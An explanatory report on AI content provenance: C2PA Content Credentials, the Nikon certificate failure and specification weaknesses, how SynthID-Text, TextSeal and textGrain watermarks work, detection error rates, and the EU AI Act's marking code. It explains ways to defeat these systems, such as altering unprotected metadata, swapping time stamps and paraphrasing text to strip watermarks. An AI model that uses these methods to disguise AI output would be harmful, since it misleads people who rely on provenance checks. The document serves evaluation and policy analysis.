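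Nikon told customers that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued, and that the credentials on their existing photographs "cannot be used as proof of provenance". PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why this didn't solve the problem. The suspension kept new users from loading certificates, but existing users could keep signing photographs if they didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's cloud service. The available validators also didn't check by default whether a manufacturer had revoked a certificate. When Horshack turned this check on, the validators rejected his fakes.

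The problem lasted beyond the first few weeks. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates Nikon's revocation of the certificate to November 2025. When the researchers later tested a signed AI image from the Nikon camera, Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit, another conforming validator, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

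C2PA made the revocation check optional because the method it allows, an online query to the certificate authority about one particular certificate, could reveal something about what a person is viewing. It recommends instead that the signing tool store proof, when it signs, that its certificate is in good standing. Older pictures then keep their valid signatures if a thief steals the key a year later, but the proof doesn't help if the camera was faulty from the start, because nobody had yet revoked its certificate when the pictures were signed. Golaszewski and colleagues would require validators to check. They also prefer downloadable lists of revoked certificates because downloading a whole list is more private than asking about one certificate, but the specification forbids using them.

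### Weaknesses in the specification

Nikon's mistake was in one product, but Golaszewski and colleagues also found flaws in the specification. They used formal methods, which analyse a protocol mathematically, and tested real validators. In one flaw, the time stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time stamp, so someone can replace it without the validator detecting the change. A lawyer who used a credential to show when a client took a photograph could be relying on an altered date.

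The specification also lets tools leave parts of a file out of the hash, partly so that people can delete private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores a photograph's location in this unprotected area. The researchers changed the location on one photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. C2PA addresses expired certificates with time stamps, but these are optional.

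The study also criticised the conformance programme, which is the clearest sign that standards for marking content are ahead of standards for testing models. C2PA presents its list of conforming products as assurance that they are secure and work together. If the study is right, the list provides less assurance than C2PA claims. Golaszewski and colleagues found that approval rested largely on companies' own reports, and that nobody examined how the products worked or read their source code. They also found that the programme set no security requirements for validators, which helps explain how two approved validators could disagree about the same Nikon image.

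One of the researchers, Neal Krawetz, is a prominent opponent of C2PA, as Goedecke notes in a blog post. But another works for the US National Security Agency, which helped write the favourable guidance of January 2025. The tests are also specific enough for others to repeat. C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4 addressed none of the remaining concerns. The researchers call the format promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

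Most of these flaws are more serious for proving that a photograph is real than for labelling AI output. A company that marks its own generator's images has no reason to forge a date or misuse a certificate. A user who wants to hide that AI made a picture doesn't need to attack the cryptography, because a screenshot usually leaves the credentials behind.

### Privacy and the choice of trusted signers

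A detailed record can also expose the person who made the file. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) point out that cameras and editing software can automatically record precise locations and details about creators. Someone filming police at a protest may not want their name attached to the footage, though some photographers do want credit for their work. The specification allows people to remove some sensitive data and calls for products to make credentials opt-in, but Kaye and Dixon warn that products could override these protections. C2PA accepts in its own study of potential harms that people could lose control of personal information, and that others could use the system to suppress speech.

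C2PA addresses privacy mainly by making personal details optional. The specification strongly encourages companies to let creators control whether a record includes certain data, and it no longer prescribes how to express a person's identity. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* recommends that soft bindings, such as watermarks, be optional too. It also recommends telling creators that a watermark could lead someone to an older manifest containing details they had since removed. This advice is good, but companies don't have to follow it, and a photographer whose employer or camera maker ignores it gets little protection from the specification.

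Kaye and Dixon also question how the system decides whom to trust. Certificate authorities judge which signers qualify, so a small newsroom could sign its photographs correctly and still appear as an unknown source. People may also trust a picture less because it has no credential, even if its creator chose not to use one. The review didn't cover the conformance programme, which had only just opened.

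In its September 2025 general reply to critics, C2PA argued that it needs its own trust list to ensure that only trusted organisations issue credentials. It added that any certificate authority can join by meeting published requirements. That is a fair reply to the charge that the list is closed, but it doesn't address who writes the requirements, which matters because several of the companies that govern C2PA also make products that need certificates.

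Apple has criticised C2PA-based systems because a failure anywhere in the editing chain can go undetected, and because they can tie a picture to a particular device or person. Its own system, Apple Reference Image, is meant to avoid these security and privacy problems. It is an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, introduced in September 2026 (Apple, 2026). The camera's sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, before the phone's software can alter them. The phone also obtains a trusted time stamp before the shot and another after it, so the photograph must date from between the two. Outsiders can't tell whether the same phone took two pictures, and Apple says it can revoke a fraudulent image without identifying the photographer.

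Apple has a commercial interest, but its criticisms overlap with those of the independent reviewers. Its decision also fits Katz and Shapiro's model, in which firms with large networks have less to gain from a shared format. Apple Reference Image certifies only real photographs, so companies can't use it to mark AI-generated content.

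## How do invisible watermarks work, and have developers agreed on one?

A screenshot of an AI-generated picture usually copies the pixels but not the Content Credentials, and pasting a chatbot's answer into an email copies only the words. Developers therefore also hide watermarks in the pixels and words themselves. Several of Google's rivals have adopted its watermark for images and audio. The big developers have at least three different methods for text, and even two companies that use the same method can't read each other's watermarks.

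### Marking a picture

Image watermarks generally come from two neural networks trained together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives a picture and a hidden message, and alters the pixels slightly to carry the message. The training software then damages the picture as people do online, for example by cropping, shrinking or compressing it, and the decoder tries to recover the message. The software adjusts both networks to reduce the encoder's visible changes to the picture and mistakes in the recovered message. Over many pictures, the encoder learns to hide the message so that it survives common edits and viewers don't notice it.

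Google DeepMind's SynthID is the watermark that rival companies have adopted. OpenAI uses it as a backup for images that lose their Content Credentials, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

A watermark is harder to hide in text than in a picture. Most of a picture's millions of pixels can change slightly without anyone noticing, but changing a letter in a sentence makes a spelling mistake. A text watermark therefore has to influence which words the model generates.

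### A tournament for every word

A language model produces text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. At each step it estimates how likely every possible next token is, then picks one at random according to those odds. A text watermark changes the source of that randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" could come next, and most readers won't mind which, so a secret key can help decide.

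*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method for this. It runs a small tournament to choose each token. Suppose the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each. The software uses the key and the last few words to give each candidate a score of 1 or 0. Suppose "overcast" gets 1 and "grey" gets 0. The software then draws two candidates at the model's odds and keeps the one with the higher score. "Grey" can win only if both draws are "grey", which has a 25% chance (50% × 50%), so the chance of "overcast" rises from 50% to 75%.

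In another sentence, the preceding words will be different and the scores may favour "grey". Sometimes both words get the same score, and the software chooses between the two draws at random. The four possible combinations are equally likely:

| Scores for "overcast" and "grey" | Chance of "overcast" | Chance that the chosen word scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
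| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.625** |

Averaged over all keys, "overcast" still appears half the time, which is the probability the model gave it. Researchers call a watermark with this property distortion-free. But a detector can look for a difference in how often words score 1, which is 62.5% of the time for words chosen with the key and 50% for words chosen without it.

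SynthID-Text then runs more rounds, each with new scores. The second round compares two first-round winners. If "overcast" scores higher again, its chance rises from 75% to about 94%, and if "grey" scores higher, the chance of "overcast" falls to about 56%. Extra rounds make the mark easier to find, but they also bring the key closer to determining every word, so a user who asks the same question several times gets more similar answers. A tournament of 30 rounds would need more than a billion draws for each token, so the software calculates the final odds directly.

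The evidence that readers don't notice watermarks is fairly good, though it comes from the developers. Google gave watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot and, according to Anthropic, found no statistically significant difference in how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Raters who compared watermarked and ordinary answers side by side didn't see a difference in quality either.

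### How a detector adds up the scores

Suppose a passage contains 200 choices like the one between "overcast" and "grey", with one tournament round for each. The detector uses the key and the preceding words to recalculate each word's score, then adds up the results, all without needing the language model. Text written without the key would score about 100, typically give or take 7, while marked text would average 125.

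Someone then has to decide how high a score counts as a mark. A detector that reports a mark at 117 or above will find about 89% of the marked passages and wrongly flag about 1% of the unmarked ones, which is its false positive rate. If the passage had only 50 such choices, a detector with the same false positive rate would find only about a quarter of the marked passages. Chance has more influence on a short total, just as 60% heads is unremarkable in ten coin tosses but very suspicious in a thousand.

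Predictable text has the same problem for another reason. If the model gives one word a 99% chance, both draws will nearly always be that word, so the scores rarely affect the choice. The chosen word's average score is then 0.505, so 200 such words would total about 101, compared with 100 for unmarked text. A detector would need more than 600 times as many of these words to gather the same evidence as it gets from evenly balanced choices.

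A lot of useful writing is predictable in this way. Anthropic points out that only one word correctly completes "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so a watermark can't influence the choice. Most of a computer program is similar because a wrong symbol would break it, although comments allow more freedom. If someone asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an essay, only the corrections can carry the watermark, and there may be too few of them to detect it.

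### Meta's TextSeal

Meta's researchers use the key differently in TextSeal, a watermark that Sander, Chang and colleagues presented in May (*TextSeal*, 2026). It builds on Gumbel-max sampling, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed for language models. The software uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate word a number between 0 and 1. It then raises each number to the power of 1 divided by that word's probability and picks the word with the highest result.

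Suppose the model gives "overcast" an 80% chance and "grey" 20%, and the key gives them the numbers 0.6 and 0.9. "Overcast" scores 0.6 to the power of 1/0.8, or about 0.53. "Grey" scores 0.9 to the power of 1/0.2, or about 0.59, so "grey" is chosen. If the number for "overcast" had been 0.7, it would have scored 0.64 and been chosen instead. Across all possible keys, "overcast" is chosen exactly 80% of the time, so this method is also distortion-free. The detector recalculates the numbers and checks whether the words in the passage have suspiciously high ones.

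In its basic form, Gumbel-max involves no randomness once the key is fixed, so a user who repeats a question gets exactly the same answer, and the model can get stuck in a loop. TextSeal avoids this by using two keys and choosing one at random for each token. The detector has no record of which key produced which token, so it averages the scores from both.

TextSeal can also find watermarked passages inside longer documents. When the researchers put 400 watermarked tokens into Wikipedia text, a test of the whole document stopped detecting them once it reached about 4,000 tokens, because the unmarked text diluted the signal. TextSeal searches section by section, and it still found the passage in a document of 12,000 tokens. It did less well when the researchers split the 400 tokens into five pieces, each too short to stand out.

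Watermarking had little effect on quality in six thousand comparisons across five languages. Raters preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the ordinary one 620 times, and had no majority preference in the rest. The model scored slightly worse on programming tests with the watermark, mainly because it sometimes left out a line its code needed, but the gap was no bigger than the variation between repeated runs.

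TextSeal also gives Meta a commercial reason to mark text. If another developer trains a model on watermarked answers, the new model picks up a trace of the watermark. Sander and colleagues propose using this trace to detect unauthorised copying.

### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. It limits how much randomness the key may remove. A choice between two equally likely words, like a coin toss, has one bit of entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Basic Gumbel-max removes the whole bit, because the key determines the word. With a limit of one half, the key could raise the chance of one word from 50% to about 89%, leaving half a bit of entropy, so repeated questions still get varied answers.

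Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) describe the procedure in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. At each step, the software sorts the vocabulary into groups and uses the key to fill a table with random numbers. The table has a row for each group and a fixed number of columns. The software then searches for odds that match those numbers as closely as possible without exceeding the budget. Each column can favour different words, but the columns must average out to the model's own odds. The model then uses one column to choose its next token, and the detector can identify that column too.

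Their analysis found that this design makes the mark harder to detect in predictable text than a Gumbel-max mark. They consider a passage of *n* tokens. Editing has left the mark on only a fraction *n*⁻ᵖ of them, and the chance that the next token isn't the model's first choice is about *n*⁻ᑫ. A larger *p* means heavier editing, and a larger *q* means more predictable text. As passages get longer, a good enough detector can find a textGrain mark if *p* + *q* is below ½, and a Gumbel-max mark if *p* + *q*/2 is below ½. If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.4, for example, the Gumbel-max mark is detectable and the textGrain mark isn't.

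That result applies to very long, heavily edited and predictable texts, so it doesn't give a detection rate for an ordinary essay. It also doesn't show that a budget is a bad idea, since Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct a simple scheme with the same budget that remains detectable where textGrain does not. They attribute textGrain's failure to its limited number of columns. Adding columns would help up to a point, but every token would take more computation to produce.

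### Which method is best?

In May, Meta's researchers wrote that TextSeal "strictly dominates" Google's SynthID-Text in detection strength. OpenAI said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text. However, Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, found no figures for those comparisons in OpenAI's documents.

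Meta's claim didn't hold up for long. In their October paper *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods and a new version of their own on 200-token answers. They set a false positive rate of 0.1% and adjusted the results so that each method left answers equally varied. They also repeated the test with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and replaces the first one it rejects. The replacement is hard to mark properly because it has to be drawn from different probabilities.

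| Method | Marked answers found | With speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain, as Meta rebuilt it | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

In ordinary use, SynthID-Text did better than TextSeal, which was supposed to dominate it. The May tests used longer answers and a larger model, and by default gave less weight to predictable words, which may explain the different result. TextSeal still led with speculative decoding.

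The paper also reports that when TextSeal uses its two keys equally, its detector needs twice as much text for the same confidence, because averaging the keys' scores halves the signal but reduces the noise by only about 29%. TextSeal2 avoids this by merging the keys into one before choosing a token.

The October figures also come from a company testing its own product. OpenAI hasn't released textGrain's code, so Meta's researchers wrote their own version, and they acknowledge that the real one may use different settings. When they followed OpenAI's procedure for speculative decoding, textGrain detected 84% of the answers, close to TextSeal2, but the model produced 5% fewer tokens in each round of drafting. For ordinary text, the three best methods perform too similarly to rank with confidence. A developer's choice may therefore depend more on speed, or on how varied it wants its answers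 to be, than on detection.

All the methods often miss watermarks in predictable text. On programming problems, TextSeal2 detected 55% of 256-token answers and SynthID-Text 50%. On competition mathematics with speculative decoding, TextSeal2 had the best result in the test, but it detected 41% of answers even at 2,048 tokens.

### What happens when someone edits the text

OpenAI's published figures use a looser false positive target of 1%. Rijo reports that textGrain's detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

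In a separate test on 400-token passages, the detector found 92% of the unedited ones, 66% of those with 10% of their words replaced, and 17% of those with 25% replaced. A person who rewrites an AI draft in their own style could easily change that much without meaning to hide anything.

Detection falls this quickly partly because each token's score also depends on the tokens before it. In Meta's tests, it depends on the previous three, so replacing one token spoils its own score and the next three. If an editor replaces 10% of tokens at random, only about 66% of the scores survive, because a token and its three predecessors must all be unchanged (0.9⁴). With 25% replaced, about 32% survive. Using fewer preceding tokens would help the watermark survive editing, but the same combinations would recur more often, which would make the key's influence on the text more repetitive.

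Deliberate rewriting does more damage to watermarks. In Meta's tests, paraphrasing the text with another language model removed almost every watermark, whichever method had produced it. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite will remove Claude's mark, but adds that it is debatable whether the result still counts as AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but text rewritten by another AI model is still AI-generated.

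Because of these limits, text watermarks are much better at identifying undisguised AI text than at catching someone who wants to deceive. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

### How far to trust a positive result

A false positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of flagged passages are marked. That depends on how many of the passages were marked to begin with. Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 passages of 400 tokens, of which 100 carry the mark. A detector with a 1% false positive rate will wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900. How many marked passages it finds depends on editing, as in OpenAI's test:

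| | Nobody edited the marked passages | 25% of their words were replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages found | 92 | 17 |
| Marked passages missed | 8 | 83 |
| False alarms | 9 | 9 |
| Flagged passages that carry the mark | 91% | 65% |

About one in eleven accusations would be wrong with unedited text, and about one in three with edited text. The publisher would also learn very little from a clean result on edited text, because about 8.5% of the passages that passed would be marked, compared with 10% of all the passages tested.

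False alarms matter even more when marked text is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 passages carried the mark and nobody had edited them, the detector would find about 9 and wrongly flag about 10 others. A university that disciplined students on this evidence alone would be wrong about half the time.

With a stricter threshold, such as Meta's false positive rate of 0.1%, the publisher would expect about one false alarm among the 900 unmarked passages but would miss more of the marked ones. Developers can control this trade-off quite precisely because they know how text written without the key should score. Meta's researchers tested TextSeal on a million Wikipedia passages, and false alarms didn't exceed the intended rate. Software such as Pangram, which looks for habits typical of AI writing, has no key and can't calculate its error rate in this way.

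Checking for several companies' marks produces more false alarms. If four independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the chance that at least one flags a given unmarked passage is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. In the publisher's pile, that would be about 35 false alarms, compared with 9 from a single detector.

Even a correct result doesn't show who wrote a text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a passage can carry Claude's mark because Claude translated, summarised or proofread a person's work. A journalist who writes an article in Polish and asks Claude to translate it will get a watermarked English version, since Claude chose every English word. A teacher or an editor would often want to treat this translation differently from an article that Claude wrote from scratch, but the detector can't distinguish them.

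### Who has adopted which watermark

Companies have come closest to a common watermark in images and audio. OpenAI began adding SynthID, Google's watermark, to images in May 2026 and extended it to audio in July. The images covered are those made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Mentat's *SynthID's truce* lists three more adopters: Nvidia, for a video tool; ElevenLabs, for audio; and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. Apple is to follow. These companies compete with Google in various ways, so their use of SynthID gives Google some control over a system its rivals depend on.

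Google committed early to its SynthID watermark for images, and others followed. This roughly fits the format game, and it is closer to Farrell and Saloner's market leadership than to the committee process that produced Content Credentials.

For text, by contrast, developers have not agreed on a single watermark. Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. OpenAI adopted Google's watermark for images but built its own, textGrain, for text, and Meta has released TextSeal. All of these text watermarks descend from a proposal Aaronson made in 2022 while working at OpenAI. The EU AI Act's requirement to mark AI-generated content is a large part of why the recent launches happened when they did.

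Companies also differ in how much of their text they mark. OpenAI is introducing textGrain in ChatGPT and Codex only for eligible users in the European Union. Companies that use its models through the API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Anthropic applies its mark worldwide, partly because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. The mark also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It may be unreliable on some older Claude models if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

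An American student's ChatGPT essay would therefore normally have no text watermark, while the same student's Claude essay might. If a teacher checks both essays and finds a mark in only one, the difference may reflect the companies' policies more than which essay involved AI.

Watermarking is harder to enforce with open-weight models. Dathathri and colleagues explain that SynthID-Text changes only how a model picks words, not the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with software that skips the watermarking step. The developer can publish a watermarking tool alongside the model but can't make people use it.

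### Who can use the detectors

Access to detectors varies by company and by type of content:

| Content | Mark | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's images and other media | SynthID | Google opened its detector globally in October 2026 |
| OpenAI's images and audio | SynthID and Content Credentials | Anyone, through a website or an API |
| OpenAI's text | textGrain | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
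| Claude's text | A version of SynthID-Text | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and some business customers |
| Files made by Claude | Content Credentials | Anyone, through a free checker |

At launch, OpenAI's public tool covered only OpenAI's content, even though it checks for SynthID, a watermark that uses Google's technology. If the tool finds nothing, the result is inconclusive. OpenAI says it wants to support checking across companies but hasn't said when it will.

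Most readers still have no way to check a passage of text for a watermark. OpenAI decides case by case who can use its detector and keeps it off the public web, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives." The base-rate figures support that caution, since many users would treat a flag as proof. But restricting access also makes it hard for outsiders to measure how often the detectors are wrong. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Aaronson was "gratified" when the law passed but "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools.

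### Why a shared detector is difficult

Anyone can check a Content Credential with a public key, but text watermarks normally use one secret key for both marking and checking. Someone with Anthropic's key could check any passage for Claude's mark, but could also write a passage that falsely appeared to come from Claude, or confirm that they had removed a genuine mark. Companies therefore keep their keys secret, and anyone who wants to check a text has to ask the company that might have produced it.

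Using the same watermarking method doesn't let companies detect each other's marks. Google and Anthropic both use SynthID-Text's approach, but their keys differ, so Anthropic can't tell whether Gemini wrote a passage. This may be why companies haven't settled on one watermark for text, though they have started to for images. A company gains little from adopting a rival's method if it still can't detect the rival's marks.

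The number of keys could become very large. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies running the same open-weight model, each marking its output with its own key to comply with European law. Anyone checking a suspicious post would need a hundred detectors. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked passages, about 63% of unmarked passages would be flagged by at least one detector. To keep the combined rate near 1%, each detector could wrongly flag only about one unmarked passage in 10,000, and at that threshold the detectors would miss many more short or edited texts.

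A single website could pass each query to all the companies and combine their answers. People wouldn't have to guess which company to ask, and the companies could keep their keys secret. But the companies would still have to agree on how to report results and how many false alarms each could raise, and a newspaper checking a confidential document would have to send it to every company. Alternatively, the companies could give their keys to one trusted organisation, but a leak there would compromise all their watermarks.

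TextSeal2 offers a partial technical solution by merging several keys into one mark, so a company can publish one key for anyone to use and keep another secret for a stronger test. At one of the stronger settings and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the public key alone detected the mark in 67% of 200-token answers and 27% of 100-token answers. The secret key also helps the company spot attempts to fake the public signal. Sander and colleagues didn't study what else an attacker could do with the published key. Each additional key also weakens any test that uses only one key.

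## How have laws turned voluntary marking into a common rule?

The European Union, California and China have passed rules that make AI companies mark what their systems produce. The EU's rule is the broadest. It covers text as well as images, audio and video, and applies to small developers as well as large ones.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, the companies that put a generative AI system on the European market under their own name. They must mark the system's output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

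Paraphrasing with another AI model removes almost every text watermark, so a strict robustness rule would exclude all current methods for text. Because Article 50(2) requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible, a provider can argue that nothing better exists yet.

The Act also exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input. A photo app that brightens a picture needn't mark the result, but one that adds a person to it must. Cases in between raise the problem the Partnership on AI met when it tried to define a material edit.

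Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave those already on the market until 2 December. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) points out that most of the chatbots and image generators people used last summer were in this older group. *AI Act* (Jonniaux, 2026) reported on 1 December that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to mark everything they produced from the next day, but short passages of text are an exception. Nobody has to mark content that was already available before August.

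A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities will do most of the enforcing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism in October that the EU was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

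### What the code of practice requires

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives providers a method for marking content, which Article 50(2) does not. Six independent experts appointed by the EU's AI Office wrote it in consultation with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, campaign groups and governments. The code came out on 10 June, 53 days before the law took effect. Later that month, Garina (2026) noted in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the European Commission's guidelines on the transparency rules were still a draft.

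Three verbs in the code show how binding each measure is. "Will" introduces something a signatory must do, "encouraged" a recommendation, and "may" an option. The main measures for providers are:

| | Mandatory | Encouraged | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marking** | Signed metadata and a watermark | Name of the system and company, and the time of creation | Model version; fingerprints or logs of the output |
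| **Existing marks** | Try to keep metadata on files that users supply; tell users not to remove it | Preserve metadata on any platform the company runs | None |
| **Detection** | A detector for every type of mark used | Build the detector into platforms where content spreads | A tool that looks for traces of AI in unmarked content |
| **Testing** | Measure error rates before launch and regularly afterwards | Help create public benchmarks | Bring in independent experts |

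Images, audio and video need both kinds of mark, because the drafters concluded that no single technique meets all four of the law's requirements. A company can use one technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as the combination.

For text, the rule depends on length and format. A 120-word chatbot reply, or about 160 tokens, needs no mark in the chat window because the code exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking and plain text can't carry metadata. If the user exports the reply as a Word document, which can carry metadata, the provider has to add a signed record. A 300-word reply is over the 200-token threshold, so it needs a watermark even in the chat window.

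*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the minimum length for watermarking with major providers. The code gives a different reason for this threshold, that shorter text often can't carry a reliable watermark. OpenAI's tests of textGrain found that detection is still unreliable just above the threshold. The drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

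The code requires companies to sign their metadata, make tampering evident and follow established standards. It doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, concludes that only C2PA's technology meets the criteria. A specification that a group of companies wrote for voluntary use has therefore become the obvious way to satisfy a European law. C2PA leaves time stamps optional, but the code is stricter and requires one wherever the system knows the time. The code doesn't require products to pass C2PA's conformance programme.

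The code is much less exact about how well a mark must work. Signatories have to test their marks against screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, repeated translation, printing and rescanning, and deliberate attacks. But the code sets no maximum error rate, and each company uses its own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two companies could report that they comply after testing their watermarks on different texts at different false positive rates. Buyers and regulators would struggle to compare the results, just as they would with two developers' virology tests.

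### Who gets to check

Providers that sign the code must offer their detectors for free. Those with fewer than a million monthly users can charge for very heavy use if their detector is expensive to run, but regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get free access.

The public must be able to use the detector if the content could reach the public. Text watermarks are the exception because they are less reliable. Until better methods arrive, a company may limit their detectors to experts with a legitimate need. OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on their text detectors roughly fit this exception, so a reader may be unable to check an anonymous article even if the provider follows every rule in the code.

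The code deals fairly well with the worry that a newspaper would have to hand over a confidential document to have it checked. The detector's operator may use the document only for the check, with narrow exceptions such as security, and must delete it immediately afterwards. On request, the operator must supply a signed copy of the result with a hash of the document. With this, an editor could later show which file the detector had checked without relying on a screenshot.

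If a company replaces its detector, the new one has to recognise the old marks. A company that closes down must give its detector to the authorities. Otherwise, years of marked content could become impossible to check.

### A common way to detect watermarks

People who find an unfamiliar audio clip often won't know whose detector to try. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to reduce this problem, and they can choose from several approaches:

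- Companies can adopt a common access method, so that one checking tool sends the clip to the relevant detectors and understands all their answers.
- They can add a "signpost", an openly readable mark that shows which company's detector to use.
- A group of signatories can run a shared detector that any other signatory may join.
- They can use another method that works about as well.

A signpost would help most with the false alarms that build up when a checker runs many companies' detectors, because the checker would need to run only one. But the signpost has to survive editing, which is difficult in text, and someone could forge one to send a checker to the wrong company. The code requires safeguards against misuse but leaves companies to work out what those safeguards should be.

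This deadline resembles the format game, except that the firms now have to coordinate. The law still doesn't choose a format for them. If Google used signposts and OpenAI joined a shared detector, both might meet the February deadline, but a newspaper would still need two ways to check whether content was AI-generated.

Signatories are supposed to work on these questions in two task forces. The European Commission planned to launch them in September 2026, but its page about the signatories, last updated on 18 November, still listed the launch as upcoming and reported no results. European standards bodies had little to offer when the code appeared. Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that, except for signed metadata, standards for making marks work together had yet to be developed, and that watermarking needed standards for the technology and access to detectors. The law has therefore turned an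 existing agreement on metadata into something close to a rule, but it has set a deadline for watermarks before there is an agreed standard to adopt.

### Labels that people can see

The Act makes providers responsible for hidden marks and gives a separate duty to deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems in their work. Deployers must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake, meaning that AI made or altered it and it could pass for a real person, place or event. They must also disclose when AI has generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For example, a local paper can print an AI-drafted report of a council meeting without a label if an editor checks it and takes responsibility for it, but a website that publishes such reports automatically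 must label them.

The second half of the code explains how to do this. A visual label must show the letters "AI" prominently enough for people to notice without clicking, and the EU provides a free icon. An audio deepfake normally starts with a short spoken notice. Films, satire and art can use a less intrusive disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

These duties don't cover people who use AI privately. If someone sends friends an AI-generated picture, the file may carry two hidden marks while the friends see what looks like an ordinary photograph. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". A messaging app could read the marks and display a label, but the code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

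Massin (2026), by contrast, warned in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that people would find it harder to get clear context if online content were "flooded with overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures". She also argued that more regulation while the technology was still changing could work against Europe's aim of becoming simpler and more competitive. Her point about labels is a good one, and Meta raised much the same problem in its case study for the Partnership on AI, but it hardly applies to hidden marks, which can't clutter a page. Google was already using both C2PA and its own SynthID when it signed, so the marking rules required little that was new to it.

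### What a company gains by signing

Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duty also applies to those who don't sign. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance anywhere in the EU. The authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the code.

Companies that do not sign the code must show that their own measures are adequate, and different national authorities will assess them separately. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* warns that they may have to compare their measures with the code's and answer more requests for information. The code therefore becomes a standard of comparison even for companies that reject it. For example, a company that wants to use only a watermark would probably have to explain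 why it does not need signed metadata.

The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so an authority could still find a signatory in breach. Signatories must accept the whole section for providers, the whole section for deployers, or both. They can withdraw later, but they then lose the benefits.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, up from 95 and 192 in September. The European Commission counts 266 different signatories, so 56 must have signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, which shows that the duty extends well beyond AI laboratories. The deployers include the National Bank of Romania and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites.

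Many well-known AI companies are missing from the providers' list:

- Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and SpaceXAI
- Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI and ElevenLabs, which make tools for images or audio
- the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek

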